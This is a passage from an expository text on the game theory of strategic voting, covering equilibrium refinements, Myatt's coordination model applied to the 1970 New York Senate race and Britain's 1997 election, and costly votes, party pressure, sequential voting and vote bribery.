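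The prediction depends on B's supporters working out that their colleagues will never vote for B. *Scoring Rule Voting Games and Dominance Solvability* (Buenrostro and Dhillon, 2003) cites experiments on other games in which people rarely chose dominated strategies but usually stopped reasoning after one to three rounds of elimination. The example needs only two rounds, so this is not a strong objection to it, but predictions that need many rounds are less convincing.

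Dhillon and Lockwood (2002) prove that repeated elimination also cannot remove a *strict* equilibrium, in which every voter would be worse off by switching. If the museum requires unanimity, nine votes for A and nine votes for B are both strict equilibria, because any trustee who switched would prevent the chosen wing from being built. So even perfectly logical trustees can't work out which wing to vote for by elimination alone.

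### Allowing for mistakes

Voters sometimes mark the wrong box, and officials sometimes miscount. *Trembling-hand* refinements, an idea the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1975, exclude equilibria that depend on nobody ever making a mistake. Under these refinements, each voter's ballot must still be a best reply when every other voter has a very small chance of casting a different vote from the one they intended.

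The possibility of mistakes removes the bad equilibrium with three voters. Suppose all three intend to vote for b, but each has a probability ε of voting for a by mistake. Each voter is pivotal if exactly one of the other two makes a mistake, which has probability 2ε(1 − ε). If a is worth 1 to her and b is worth 0, voting for a increases her expected payoff by that amount. For ε = 0.01 the gain is only about 0.02, but voting for b never brings any gain. In any vote on a single proposal, mistakes of this kind leave only the sincere equilibrium, because everyone has some chance of being pivotal.

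With two wings, the same mistakes make sincere voting unstable. Consider a B supporter in the committee divided five to four at T = 6. Five of her colleagues intend to vote for A and three for B. Her vote can get A built if exactly six colleagues vote for A, which takes one mistake by a B voter and has probability roughly 3ε. Her vote can get B built if exactly six colleagues vote for B, which takes three mistakes by A voters and has probability roughly 10ε³.

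If ε is 0.01, they are about 2.8% and 0.001%. She should therefore vote for A unless she values B nearly 3,000 times as much as A, with each compared to having no wing.

This reasoning excludes every divided vote. When the nine trustees split, a trustee on the smaller side has at least five colleagues voting for the other wing. Fewer mistakes are needed to make her vote decisive for that wing than for her own, so she should join the larger side. Only the two unanimous votes remain, one for A and one for B. Both are stable, even though four trustees vote insincerely in one and five in the other.

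The conclusion changes if each vote has a small chance of going uncounted by mistake, as Messner and Polborn assume. Under plurality, this assumption excludes sincere voting in the example with eleven voters, where C has six votes, B three and A two. If one of A's two supporters switches to B, the loss of two C votes would produce a tie between B and C. If she stays with A, C still wins unless at least three votes are lost. She prefers B to C, so she gains by switching. Messner and Polborn prove that when votes can be lost, at most two candidates receive any votes in equilibrium.

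A fixed threshold makes lost votes much less useful as a test. If five trustees vote for A and seven votes are needed, the loss of some ballots can never bring A closer to passing. No trustee is ever pivotal, so the sincere equilibrium survives, as do the other 251 equilibria in which the museum gets no wing. Lost votes don't even exclude the equilibrium in which all nine trustees vote against a single wing that six of them want. A claim that sincere voting survives small mistakes therefore has to specify the kind of mistake.

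Selten's original definition of a *perfect* equilibrium is more permissive, because the equilibrium needs to survive only one pattern of increasingly rare mistakes, and some mistakes can be much more likely than others. *Sophisticated voting and equilibrium refinements under plurality rule* (De Sinopoli, 2000) shows that, whatever the voters' preferences, this requirement can rule out the election of at most one candidate, a candidate who would lose a two-way contest with every rival.

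Obraztsova and colleagues find that making all mistakes equally likely does not help much under plurality. For almost all payoffs, if a majority prefers a to c but at least three voters prefer c to a, there is a stable equilibrium in which a wins and everybody votes for a or c. The voters can ignore a third candidate whom they all like better, because it would take too many mistakes to bring that candidate into contention. The requirement can also exclude every equilibrium, as it does in Obraztsova and colleagues' example with nine voters and six candidates.

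The results for the two wings are similar to De Sinopoli's. Assuming that mistakes are equally likely excludes the status quo, which everyone ranks last, but doesn't determine which wing the trustees build.

### Letting groups switch together

Many bad outcomes are Nash equilibria because no voter can gain by switching alone. In 1959 the game theorist Robert Aumann proposed a stricter test, *strong* equilibrium, which requires that no group of players can all gain by changing their choices together.

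With one proposal, sincere voting passes this test, as shown earlier. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) notes the reason, which is that no change can benefit two group members who disagree about which of two outcomes is better.

The test also excludes all 256 equilibria in which the museum rejects a wing that six trustees want, because the six could pass it together. It excludes equilibria in which the wing passes only because some opponents vote for it, since those opponents could defeat it together. Eight equilibria remain, in which all six supporters vote yes and each of the three opponents may vote either way. The outcome is the same as under sincere voting, but the opponents' votes need not be sincere.

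With two wings at T = 6, sincere voting fails the test because two B supporters would gain by switching to A together. Every equilibrium in which no wing is built fails too. All 46 equilibria in which A is built pass the test, as do 40 of the 46 in which B is built. In the other six, all five A supporters vote for B while two B supporters vote for A, so the A supporters could switch together and get their favourite built.

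Unanimous votes for A and for B are both strong equilibria. Replacing either wing with the other would take at least seven votes, but only four trustees prefer B to A and only five prefer A to B. So communication among the trustees would ensure that they build something, but once everyone expected either wing, no group could gain by changing the plan.

Aumann's test can exclude every equilibrium. Suppose three trustees choose among designs a, b and c by majority, and all rank building nothing last. From best to worst, the first ranks the designs a, b, c, the second b, c, a, and the third c, a, b. Whichever design wins, two trustees prefer the same alternative and can pass it together.

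A milder requirement, *coalition-proofness*, considers only agreements that no smaller group within the coalition would want to break. The two B supporters' agreement to vote for A meets this condition because, once they have switched, each is pivotal, so going back to B would leave the museum without a wing.

Messner and Polborn combine a version of coalition-proofness with lost votes. In their model, voters who rank all the candidates identically have a leader who recommends how to vote, and leaders can coordinate if none of them would then want to cheat. Under plurality, a candidate is certain to win if more voters like that candidate best than prefer any particular rival to that candidate. In the example with eleven voters, six like C best and five prefer A or B to C, so C wins, and this rules out the equilibria that elect A.

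This refinement often leaves a single outcome, which the others do not often do in plurality elections. But it assumes much more organisation among voters than the basic game, in which each voter chooses alone. It suits parties in a legislature better than trustees who cast secret ballots without meeting first.

### A slight preference for honesty

Another way to exclude equilibria is to change what voters want. A voter with *truth bias* gets a tiny extra benefit from voting for her favourite. The benefit is too small to outweigh any effect on the outcome, so it determines her vote only if she is not pivotal.

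With one proposal, sincere voting is the only equilibrium under truth bias. A pivotal voter already votes sincerely in any equilibrium, and truth bias makes a voter who is not pivotal do the same.

With two wings at T = 6, 17 equilibria remain. One is the sincere vote of five to four, in which nobody is pivotal and the museum gets no wing. In six others, A passes with exactly seven votes, cast by its five supporters and two of the four B supporters. Those two vote insincerely because A would fail if either switched. In the remaining ten, B passes with the votes of its four supporters and three of the five A supporters.

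Truth bias rules out the unanimous votes. The winning wing has two votes to spare, so any trustee who dislikes it would rather vote for her favourite. This removes the margin of safety that equally likely mistakes give trustees a reason to build up, so the two rules have no equilibrium in common in this game.

Similarly, *Equilibria of Plurality Voting* (Elkind, Markakis and colleagues, 2014) proves that in any equilibrium of a plurality election with truth-biased voters, everyone votes either for their favourite or for a candidate who wins or ties for first place.

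Elkind and colleagues also study "lazy" voters, who prefer to abstain when they are not pivotal. With lazy voters, exactly one person votes in any plurality equilibrium that has a single winner. The committee with six supporters of a single wing and T = 5 has two equilibria with lazy voters. In one, the six supporters vote and the wing passes. In the other, nobody votes and the wing fails, and no supporter gains by voting because a single vote would not be enough to pass it. Unlike a slight preference for honesty, a slight preference for abstaining therefore does not exclude the bad outcome.

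In *Empirical Analysis of Plurality Election Equilibria*, Thompson, Lev and colleagues (2013) measured the effect of truth bias by computer. They generated 1,000 plurality elections with ten voters and five candidates, giving each voter a random ranking of the candidates. A voter's payoff fell by 1 for each place lower the winner stood in that voter's ranking, and voting sincerely added one millionth. Listing every payoff in one such game would take almost 100 million numbers, so they used a more compact representation and then searched for every equilibrium in which no voter randomises.

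| Requirement | Equilibria per election |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | More than 1,000,000 |
| Nash equilibrium without weakly dominated votes | More than 100,000 |
| Nash equilibrium with truth bias | At most 30, with a median of 3 |

Sincere voting by everyone was an equilibrium in 63% of the elections. In 80%, at least one equilibrium elected the candidate who would have won under sincere voting. On average, that candidate won in 42% of the equilibria with truth bias, compared with 22% without it.

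Truth bias also tended to improve the outcomes. Any candidate could win in some equilibrium without it, but in 93% of the elections it ruled out a win by the candidate who gave the voters the lowest total payoff. Although truth bias eliminated many equilibria, only 4.4% of the elections had a single possible outcome.

These figures are for plurality elections with random preferences and are not estimates of how often sincere voting is an equilibrium in a real committee. Under a threshold rule, the proportion depends heavily on T, as the earlier count for nine trustees showed.

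Truth bias can also leave an election with no equilibrium unless voters randomise. According to Thompson and colleagues, Dutta and Laslier had already shown that this can happen in plurality elections with an odd number of voters, starting at five. Thompson and colleagues found that it can also happen with an even number, as it did in 1.1% of their elections with ten voters. It was much more common when they made the number of voters odd.

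This cannot happen in a threshold game without indifference in which T + 1 is more than half of n. If sincere voting is not an equilibrium, a single voter's switch produces one, as shown above. The voter who switched is pivotal, so truth bias does not affect her choice, and everyone else still votes sincerely. This works because the number of votes needed to pass is fixed. Under plurality, the number needed to win depends on the strongest rival's total, so one voter's switch can give another voter a reason to switch.

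*A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* (2014) combines truth bias with slight uncertainty about the tally. Each voter considers the tally she expects and others close to it. She may vote strategically if her vote could matter in any of these tallies, and otherwise votes sincerely. The paper gives conditions under which an equilibrium exists and under which voters who start with sincere votes and change their votes one at a time reach an equilibrium within 3nm steps, where m is the number of candidates.

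In the two-wing committee, suppose each trustee thinks that the number of her colleagues voting for A could be one higher or lower than expected, and likewise for B. Starting from the sincere vote of five to four, a B supporter sees five colleagues voting for A. There might be six, so she switches. A second B supporter now sees six and switches. A third sees seven, which might really be six, and switches too. The last one sees eight. Even if the true number is seven, A passes without her, so truth bias keeps her voting for B. A wins by eight votes to one, one more than it needs, so uncertainty about a single vote is enough to get a wing built.

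Truth bias may exclude few equilibria when voters are more uncertain about one another's preferences. Thompson and colleagues also studied 50 elections in which voters knew only the probabilities of six possible rankings, not one another's actual rankings. With truth bias, each election had fewer than 28 equilibria in which all voters with the same ranking vote alike. In 76% of the elections, removing truth bias added only five such equilibria, one for each candidate, in which everyone votes for that candidate regardless of their preferences.

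Truth bias excluded few other equilibria because uncertainty about preferences usually gives every voter some chance of being pivotal. In most of the remaining equilibria, two candidates were in contention and each voter chose the one they preferred. In most of the elections, any two of the five candidates could be the contenders, even if every voter preferred a third candidate to both.

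## What voters know about each other's preferences

The voters in Thompson and colleagues' last set of elections knew how likely each ranking was. In a large electorate, this is almost as good as knowing everyone's ranking, because individual differences average out and voters can predict the vote shares closely. Voters behave differently if they have to work out for themselves which challenger is ahead.

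### When everyone knows who leads

In the qualified-majority game, two challengers, A and B, face a status quo that every voter likes least. Suppose everyone knows that each voter will choose A with probability p, independently of the others. A single vote is then

(p/(1 − p))²ᵀ⁻ⁿ⁺¹

times as likely to elect A as to elect B. The table gives this ratio when A has a small lead, with p = 52%.

| Other voters | T | Chance of electing A ÷ chance of electing B |
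|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 60 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 9 million |

With 1,000 other voters, a supporter of B should vote for A unless her gain from B over the status quo is nine million times her gain from A. Nearly all of B's supporters therefore switch, which increases A's lead and gives the rest more reason to follow. In a committee of nine with the same 52%, only B's supporters who are almost indifferent between A and B have a reason to switch.

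Palfrey (1989), in *A Mathematical Proof of Duverger's Law*, proves a similar result for large plurality elections. Each voter values their favourite of three candidates at 1, their least favourite at 0 and the other at some v in between. Everyone knows the distribution from which these preferences are drawn, and nobody votes for their least favourite. If one candidate is expected to trail both rivals, then as the electorate grows, any tie for first place becomes almost certain to be between the two leaders. A voter who prefers the trailing candidate should therefore vote for whichever leader she likes better, however close v is to 0, and the trailing candidate's share of the vote falls towards zero.

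The law in the title is the political scientist Maurice Duverger's claim that single-ballot plurality elections favour two-party systems. Palfrey's argument also works with more than three candidates. Cox (1994), in *Strategic Voting Equilibria under the Single Nontransferable Vote*, extends the idea to districts that elect several members but give each voter one vote. In the equilibria Cox considers most natural, the number of candidates who receive votes is one more than the number of seats.

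These results do not determine which two candidates survive. As in smaller elections, any pair can be the contenders if voters expect them to be. Myerson and Weber (1993), in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, define equilibrium as a result that justifies the voters' beliefs about who the contenders are. If the disliked status quo is one of the two contenders, everyone who opposes it votes for the same challenger, and some of them must vote insincerely.

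### Equilibria in which the challengers tie

Palfrey finds an exception when the two weaker of three candidates, or all three, have exactly equal support. In a large electorate, all three can then keep their votes. He thinks such cases are unlikely, but suggests India as an example, with one dominant party and several smaller ones of roughly equal strength.

Voters can also produce a tie by voting strategically. Suppose there are 1,000 other voters, T = 600, and 55% of a large electorate prefer A while 45% prefer B. If A's expected share of the vote were 49.99%, a vote for B would be about 1.1 times as likely to be decisive as a vote for A. A's supporters would then switch to B if they valued A less than 1.1 times as much as B. If these voters made up just over 5% of the electorate, A's share would fall from 55% to the expected 49.99%.

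In this equilibrium, supporters of the more popular challenger switch to the less popular one. Myatt calls the construction "somewhat crazy". It is also delicate, because if voters expected A to receive 49.5% instead, a vote for B would be about 55 times as likely to be decisive, and almost all of A's supporters would switch.

Real elections often fit neither pattern. In New York's 1970 Senate election, a liberal candidate needed about 63.5% of the liberal vote to beat Buckley. The shares were as follows.

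| Candidate | Share of all votes | Share of the liberal vote |
|---|---|---|
| James Buckley (conservative) | 38.82% | – |
| Richard Ottinger (liberal) | 36.84% | 60.2% |
| Charles Goodell (liberal) | 24.34% | 39.8% |

If all liberal voters had known that Ottinger led Goodell and had voted strategically, Goodell should have received almost no votes. The two liberal candidates were also not close to a tie.

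### A model in which voters must judge who leads

Myatt's 2007 paper explains such results by removing the common knowledge of who leads. Compared with a Buckley victory, liberal voter i values an Ottinger victory at uᵢ(O) and a Goodell victory at uᵢ(G), both positive. Only their ratio matters to her vote, and the model uses its logarithm:

rᵢ = ln(uᵢ(O)/uᵢ(G)) = η + εᵢ.

If rᵢ is positive, she prefers Ottinger. If she values Goodell twice as much as Ottinger, rᵢ is ln(1/2), or about −0.69. The term η is the same for all liberals and measures Ottinger's overall appeal relative to Goodell's. The term εᵢ is the voter's individual taste, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance ξ². The proportion of liberals who truly prefer Ottinger is therefore Φ(η/ξ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

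A voter knows her own rᵢ but not how it divides into η and εᵢ, so she does not know how popular Ottinger is. She also receives a private signal of η, for example from talking to other people. Her own preference is weak evidence of what others like, so she combines it with the signal to form an estimate eᵢ of η. The errors in these estimates have variance κ². If her information is as good as learning the preferences of m randomly chosen liberals, including herself, then κ² = ξ²/m.

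In these terms, the earlier rule for choosing between two challengers tells her to vote for Ottinger if

rᵢ + ln(Pr(exactly T others vote for Ottinger)/Pr(exactly T others vote for Goodell)) > 0.

When everyone knew p, this ratio of probabilities grew without limit as the electorate grew. Here it approaches a finite limit, because the voter remains unsure of η, and hence of the vote shares, even though individual tastes still average out. The limit is the likelihood that Ottinger's share is exactly γ, the required share of the liberal vote, divided by the likelihood that Goodell's is.

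Myatt shows that the logarithm of this ratio is b × eᵢ in equilibrium, so a liberal votes for Ottinger if rᵢ + b × eᵢ is positive. The number b measures how strongly voters respond to their estimates, and it must satisfy

b = 2Φ⁻¹(γ) × √(ξ² + (b² + 2b)κ²) / (κ²(1 + b)).

The right-hand side falls as b rises, so there is only one positive solution.

This equilibrium is unique only among those that meet four conditions. All voters must use the same rule, and a stronger preference for a challenger or a higher estimate of his support must never make a voter less likely to choose him. Each challenger must get votes from some types of voter. The rule must be a best reply for almost all types once the electorate is large enough, which is not quite the same as a Nash equilibrium in an electorate of fixed size.

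Dropping the third condition brings back the two equilibria in which every liberal votes for the same candidate. Myatt notes that they disappear again if some voters on each side see no value in their second choice. A sincere vote is then weakly dominant for those voters, so both challengers always receive some votes.

### Why strategic voting by others makes a voter more cautious

In Myatt's model, each voter who deserts the trailing challenger gives the others less reason to do the same, whereas in the usual bandwagon account of strategic voting, each desertion gives them more. A numerical version of the New York case shows why. In this example, each voter's information is as informative as a sample of 25 liberals. Myatt sets ξ² at 1.056, which means that when the challengers are equally popular, half of each one's supporters value him at least twice as much as the other. The table shows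 the choice of a voter who estimates that 55% of liberals prefer Ottinger.

| | If all others vote sincerely | In equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| True support at which Ottinger just reaches 63.5% of the votes | 63.5% | 53.7% |
| True support for Ottinger at which Goodell just reaches 63.5% | 36.5% | 46.3% |
| Strength of her response, b | 16.8 | 4.5 |
| Chance of electing Ottinger ÷ chance of electing Goodell | 8.7 | 1.8 |

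If the others vote sincerely, her vote can elect Goodell only if Ottinger's true support is 36.5%, far below her estimate. She should therefore vote for Ottinger unless she values Goodell more than 8.7 times as much.

If the other voters respond to their own estimates, a small lead in true support produces a much larger lead in votes. Ottinger and Goodell each need the true support of only 53.7% of liberals to win. The situations in which each has just that much support are close together, so a Goodell supporter's information is less useful for telling which is more likely. If Ottinger's true support is 55%, he wins without her vote. Her vote matters only if she has overestimated his support, and in that case he may be the less popular of the two. She should now stay with Goodell if she values him more than 1.8 times as much as Ottinger.

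Only some voters therefore switch. Voters with strong preferences stay with their favourite, and those who think, sometimes wrongly, that their favourite is ahead have no reason to switch. Some of Ottinger's supporters even switch to Goodell because they mistakenly think he is ahead. On balance, though, switching helps the more popular challenger.

Better private information increases switching, but slowly. Quadrupling the information would quadruple the average incentive to vote strategically if the others voted sincerely, but in equilibrium it eventually only doubles that incentive. When private information is almost perfect, nearly everyone votes for the more popular challenger. This resembles Palfrey's outcome, except that the equilibrium, within Myatt's class, now determines which challenger they support.

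The model can also be used to estimate, from an election result, how people would have voted sincerely. For New York, Myatt finds that if voters' information was worth a sample of 25, 52.8% of liberals truly preferred Ottinger, or about 32% of all voters. Strategic voting would then have gained him roughly 270,000 votes on net, but not enough to win. In this case, only about 64% of liberals correctly judge that Ottinger is the more popular of the two liberal candidates. If their information had been worth a sample of 50, the same true support would have given him about 64% of the liberal vote and a narrow victory.

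These estimates depend heavily on the assumed quality of the information. The totals would be the same if 60.2% of liberals preferred Ottinger and everyone voted sincerely.

### The British election of 1997

Myatt also applies the model to Britain's 1997 general election, in which Labour and the Liberal Democrats both opposed an unpopular Conservative government. In 270 of 527 English constituencies, the Conservatives won between a third and a half of the three parties' votes, so their opponents needed to coordinate to be sure of defeating them. Myatt treats each constituency as a separate threshold game with the Conservative as the status quo.

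Here the quality of information depends on how similar neighbours are. Voters who learn only from their own community cannot remove its bias by talking to more of its members. If communities account for 20% of the variation in preferences, any number of these conversations gives no more information than a random sample of five voters. The table shows how the results vary with this percentage. The last column covers people who prefer the trailing challenger and judge the two challengers' support correctly.

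| Variation due to community | Equivalent random sample | Conservative seats lost to strategic voting | Supporters of the trailing challenger who switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 77 | 35.8% |
| 10% | 10 | 62 | 31.9% |
| 20% | 5 | 47 | 26.3% |
| 30% | 3.3 | 24 | 21.9% |
| 40% | 2.5 | 22 | 18.1% |
| 50% | 2 | 18 | 14.6% |

Myatt favours the 20% row, in which the Conservatives lost 36 seats to Labour and 11 to the Liberal Democrats because of strategic voting. The switching rate of 26.3% is close to an estimate by the political scientist Stephen Fisher, who calculated from survey data that 24.4% of third-party supporters who might have gained by voting strategically did so. The survey also supports the idea that voters were poorly informed, since about half of those whose favourite party came third in their constituency had expected it to come second.

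The close match is only weak evidence for the model, because other reasonable values for the community effect give rates from 15% to 36%, and Fisher's estimate covers all English constituencies. The calculation also assumes that every Labour and Liberal Democrat supporter ranked the Conservatives last, but a significant proportion of Liberal Democrats ranked Labour last. Myatt describes the results as no more than indicative.

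A better test is the model's prediction that, for a given gap between the trailing and leading challengers, strategic voting increases with the disliked candidate's lead. Many people expect the opposite, because a single vote is more likely to matter in a close contest. In the model, only the relative chances of electing each challenger count. A larger lead raises the share that a challenger needs, which moves the two decisive situations further apart and strengthens the incentive to switch. Across the elections of 1987, 1992 and 1997, Fisher found more strategic voting where the winning margin was larger, although the effect was weak and significant only at the 10% level.

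### Public polls

So far, all information about who leads has been private. Myatt then adds a public signal, such as a published opinion poll, that every voter sees and knows the others have seen. Voters respond to their private estimates as strongly as before, but now also lean towards the challenger who is ahead in the poll. Each voter knows that the others are leaning the same way, which gives her a reason to lean further and restores the bandwagon effect that private information had suppressed.

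If the public signal is imprecise enough that its variance is more than b times that of the private estimates, this process settles down and both challengers keep some support. In the New York example, b is 4.5 and private information is as precise as a sample of 25, so the public signal must be less precise than a sample of 25/4.5, or about 5.6. A public poll of six randomly chosen liberals would violate this condition. An equilibrium with divided support would still exist, but voters in it would lean against the candidate who was ahead in the poll. It would also be unstable, because if voters repeatedly adjusted their votes to what they expected of one another, they would move away from it until they all backed the same challenger.

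Such a small poll can outweigh much better private information because each voter learns something from it about what everyone else believes. This effect depends on whether voters share the knowledge, rather than its source. If voters remember the same accurate poll differently, Myatt treats what each remembers as a private signal.

The assumption that private information dominates is plausible for British constituencies, because the 1997 campaign had 47 national polls but only 29 local ones, which covered 26 of the 659 constituencies. It is harder to accept for a Senate race, where the whole state is one electorate. With these numbers, the model predicts that nearly all liberals in New York would have voted for the same candidate if every voter had seen even one credible statewide poll. Liberals instead split their votes, which suggests that many either ignored the polls or voted sincerely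 anyway.

### Public evidence about the facts, with three outcomes

A public signal about the facts can have the same effect. Dewan and Myatt (2006), in *Leading the Party*, study party members choosing between policies A and B. If neither policy gets enough support, the party splits, which is the worst outcome for everyone. All members want the better policy but do not know which it is. The logarithm of the ratio of A's value to B's is λθ, where θ is an unknown fact about the political situation and λ measures how much the choice depends on it. Each member has a private signal of θ with variance 1/ψ.

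If both policies need the same share of the votes, there is an equilibrium in which members vote for A when their signal is positive and for B when it is negative. They are all voting sincerely. Suppose a leader then makes a speech that accurately reports her own signal, s, which is no better than anyone else's. The result depends on

R = (Φ⁻¹(share needed for A) + Φ⁻¹(share needed for B)) × √ψ / λ.

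Dewan and Myatt call this *Michels' ratio*, after Robert Michels, who argued that democratic parties come under the control of a few leaders. If R is above 1, all members follow the leader and ignore their own signals. If R is below 1, members still use their signals, but the dividing line between the two votes moves from 0 to −s × R/(1 − R).

Suppose each policy needs 75% of the votes, λ = 2 and ψ = 1, so that R is about 0.67. The leader reports a signal of 0.5 in favour of A. A member whose own signal is −0.8 averages the two and estimates θ at −0.15, so she still thinks B is slightly better. But she votes for A, because her signal is above the dividing line, which has moved to about −1.04. Voting sincerely was a best reply before the speech, but it no longer is, because she now knows that her colleagues are moving towards A.

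With λ = 1, choosing the better policy matters less, R rises to about 1.35, and the whole party follows the speech. If k leaders pool their signals before speaking, they can achieve this whenever k × R is above 1, so two are enough when λ = 2. There is also a restraint on the bandwagon. If the others lean towards A, B can come close to success only if the facts strongly favour it, so a member whose vote would be decisive for B has more reason to choose B. R measures the strength of the bandwagon relative to this restraint. Dewan and Myatt (2007), in the published version of *Leading the Party*, note that the model also applies to voters in plurality elections who care only about the result.

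With two options, public evidence makes sincere voting safer, because the threshold no longer has to suit the evidence. In *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002) show that when the evidence is private, the threshold must also suit it in groups whose members have identical preferences but differ in their ability to identify the better option. With three outcomes, public evidence can have the opposite effect. If the museum's trustees are choosing between two wings, a published forecast of visitor numbers helps each trustee decide which wing she prefers, but it also helps her predict which wing her colleagues will support, and she may have good reason to join them.

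## Votes that carry a cost or a bribe, and votes followed by another vote

When one proposal faces the status quo, a sincere vote is never worse than an insincere one if voters care only about the outcome and no later decision depends on the vote. Many real votes fail one of these conditions. A legislator who defies her party may lose a promotion, a developer may pay a neighbour for his vote, and a parliament that adopts an amendment must still vote on the bill.

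### When a yes vote has a price

If voting yes costs a supporter c, whatever the outcome, she should do it only if her chance of being pivotal times her gain v from the proposal exceeds that cost:

Pr(y = T) × v > c.

The museum trustee whose sincere vote was worth about 0.044 would therefore vote against a wing she wants if voting for it cost her 0.05. If she were certain that she was not pivotal, any cost would make her vote against it.

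Bolle builds a model around such costs. Suppose five committee members each gain 10 if a proposal passes, a yes vote costs 1, and the proposal needs three votes (T = 2). If all five vote sincerely, each ends up with 9. A member who voted no instead would end up with 10, because the proposal would still pass. Sincere voting is therefore not an equilibrium, even though all five want the proposal to pass.

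| Yes votes | Who gains by switching? | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody, since a lone yes vote costs 1 and achieves nothing | Yes |
| 1 | The yes voter, who saves 1 | No |
| 2 | Any no voter, who passes the proposal and gains 9 | No |
| 3 | Nobody, since each yes voter would lose 9 | Yes |
| 4 or 5 | Any yes voter, who saves 1 | No |

There are ten ways to choose the three yes voters, so there are eleven equilibria in which nobody randomises, and the proposal passes in ten of them. These equilibria would be the same if a yes vote cost only one cent. Truth bias rewards a sincere vote instead of charging for it.

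Bolle thinks that members would find it extremely difficult to settle on one of the ten equilibria, since nothing distinguishes the two who can avoid the cost, and suggests that they might randomise instead. With these numbers, there are two equilibria in which all five vote yes with the same probability. That probability is about 85% in one, where the proposal passes 97% of the time, and about 15% in the other, where it passes 3% of the time.

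Costs matter most to a voter who is never pivotal. From 1958, the Council of the European Economic Community gave France, West Germany and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Commission needed twelve votes to pass. Luxembourg could change the result only if the others cast exactly eleven votes in favour, which was impossible because their votes always added up to an even number. In Bolle's model, Luxembourg would therefore vote whichever way had the lower cost.

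If all six countries wanted a proposal but each faced a small cost for voting yes, the proposal would pass in four equilibria in which no country randomises. In one, the three large countries vote yes. In each of the other three, two large countries vote yes with Belgium and the Netherlands.

### Party pressure

Voters can also face pressure in opposite directions. Party leaders reward loyal legislators and punish rebels, and powerful countries pressure their allies in international organisations. Suppose a parliament of 101 members decides on a bill by simple majority (T = 50). Each member values getting their preferred outcome at 10, and defying the party lowers a member's payoff by 1.

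| Group | Members | Want the bill? | Party line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling party, loyal | 35 | Yes | Yes |
| Ruling party, dissident | 20 | No | Yes |
| Opposition, dissident | 5 | Yes | No |
| Opposition, loyal | 41 | No | No |

Only 40 members want the bill, so it would fail by a wide margin if everyone voted sincerely. But then no dissident would be pivotal, and each could save 1 by following the party. If all the dissidents do so, the bill passes with 55 votes, four more than it needs, so again nobody is pivotal. This is the only equilibrium in which nobody randomises, and the bill passes even though 61 of the 101 members oppose it.

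Pressure loses this power when a party-line vote would be very close. Suppose the ruling party had only 51 members. A ruling-party dissident could then defeat the bill by rebelling, and an opposition dissident would respond by voting for it, restoring the majority. The first rebel would then have no reason to rebel and would return to the party line. The opposition rebel would do the same, and the cycle would start again.

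In general, if both parties contain dissidents, there is no equilibrium without randomising when the party line gives exactly T or T + 1 yes votes. Otherwise, everyone follows the party line. Bolle credits the result to Groseclose and Milyo (2010) and notes that the exceptions are negligible in a national parliament but not in a small committee.

### Whether members can revise their votes

The result depends on when a vote becomes final. Groseclose and Milyo (2013), in *Sincere versus sophisticated voting when legislators vote sequentially*, start from a legislature whose members can change their votes after seeing how the others have voted. They find that the only possible equilibrium is one in which all members ignore their policy preferences. If members can revise their votes until the poll closes, a set of votes can stand only if no member wants to change their own, which is also the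 condition for an equilibrium when everyone votes at once.

Groseclose and Milyo then consider a rule under which members vote in a fixed order and cannot change their votes. An alternative now wins if and only if a majority prefers it as policy. Bolle extends this result to weighted votes and to rules that require several majorities at once.

A committee of five shows how the order helps. The proposal needs three votes, and the outcome again matters 10 to each member and the party's pressure 1. Four members want the proposal, but their party tells them to vote no. The fifth opposes it, but his party tells him to vote yes. If they all vote at once, they follow their parties and the proposal fails four to one.

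Now suppose they vote in turn, with the opponent first. He knows that the other four can pass the proposal without him and will do so if they must, so he votes yes to please his party. The proposal then needs two more votes. The second and third members can vote no because the last two will vote yes rather than let the proposal fail. It passes with three votes, as a majority wants, though only two members have voted sincerely.

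| Rule | How members vote | Which side wins |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes at once, or members can revise their votes | With their party, unless the party line gives a very close result | The side that party pressure favours |
| Members vote in a fixed order and each vote is final | With their party, unless their side would then lose a vote it can win | The side that a majority prefers |

Bolle classifies the United States Congress differently from Groseclose and Milyo. Bolle treats a Senate roll call as a sequential vote because senators vote in alphabetical order, but concedes that they may have decided beforehand. Groseclose and Milyo present a fixed order as a change that Congress could adopt, since legislators can revise their votes under its normal rules. The possibility of revision seems more important than the order in which names are called, because early voters are not committed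 if they can change their votes later.

The literature also uses "sincere" in different senses. Bolle uses it for the vote a member would cast if that vote were decisive, which fits the definition used so far. Groseclose and Milyo call a legislator sincere if he or she votes as if the vote were not decisive. The 20 ruling-party dissidents who support a bill they dislike are therefore sincere by Groseclose and Milyo's definition but not by Bolle's. Groseclose and Milyo's conclusion that legislators should tend to vote sincerely describes the same behaviour as Bolle's complaint that party whips mostly succeed.

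### Buying a majority for three cents

A bribe is a negative cost, and a well-designed one can be far cheaper than it appears. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) gives the example of three neighbours who jointly own a green area. A developer offers to buy it for very little and cover it with houses. The sale needs two votes (T = 1). Suppose each neighbour would lose 10,000 dollars if it went through.

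The developer promises each neighbour one cent for a yes vote, plus 10,000 dollars if that vote is pivotal. A neighbour then faces the following payoffs in dollars.

| Yes votes among the other two | She votes no | She votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −10,000 | −9,999.99 |

In the middle row, her vote causes the sale, but the bribe covers her loss. In the other two rows, her vote doesn't change the outcome and earns her a cent. Voting yes is better in every row, so all three neighbours vote yes. None is then pivotal, and the developer buys the land for an extra three cents in bribes. The neighbours lose 30,000 dollars in total, and this can happen even if the houses bring the developer much less than that.

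Without the bribe, no group could gain by departing from sincere voting, but with it all three neighbours would be better off if they voted no together. Talking beforehand would not help them unless they could sign a binding contract, because each would still earn a cent by breaking the agreement.

The method works at any threshold short of unanimity. Under unanimity, every yes vote is pivotal when the sale goes through, so the developer would have to pay all three neighbours in full. At lower thresholds, the developer must still be able to see how each neighbour voted, and the neighbours must believe that the developer would make the large payments if they fell due. Dal Bó also finds that votes can no longer be bought cheaply if a second party can make competing offers, though this can remain possible if entering the contest costs that party something.

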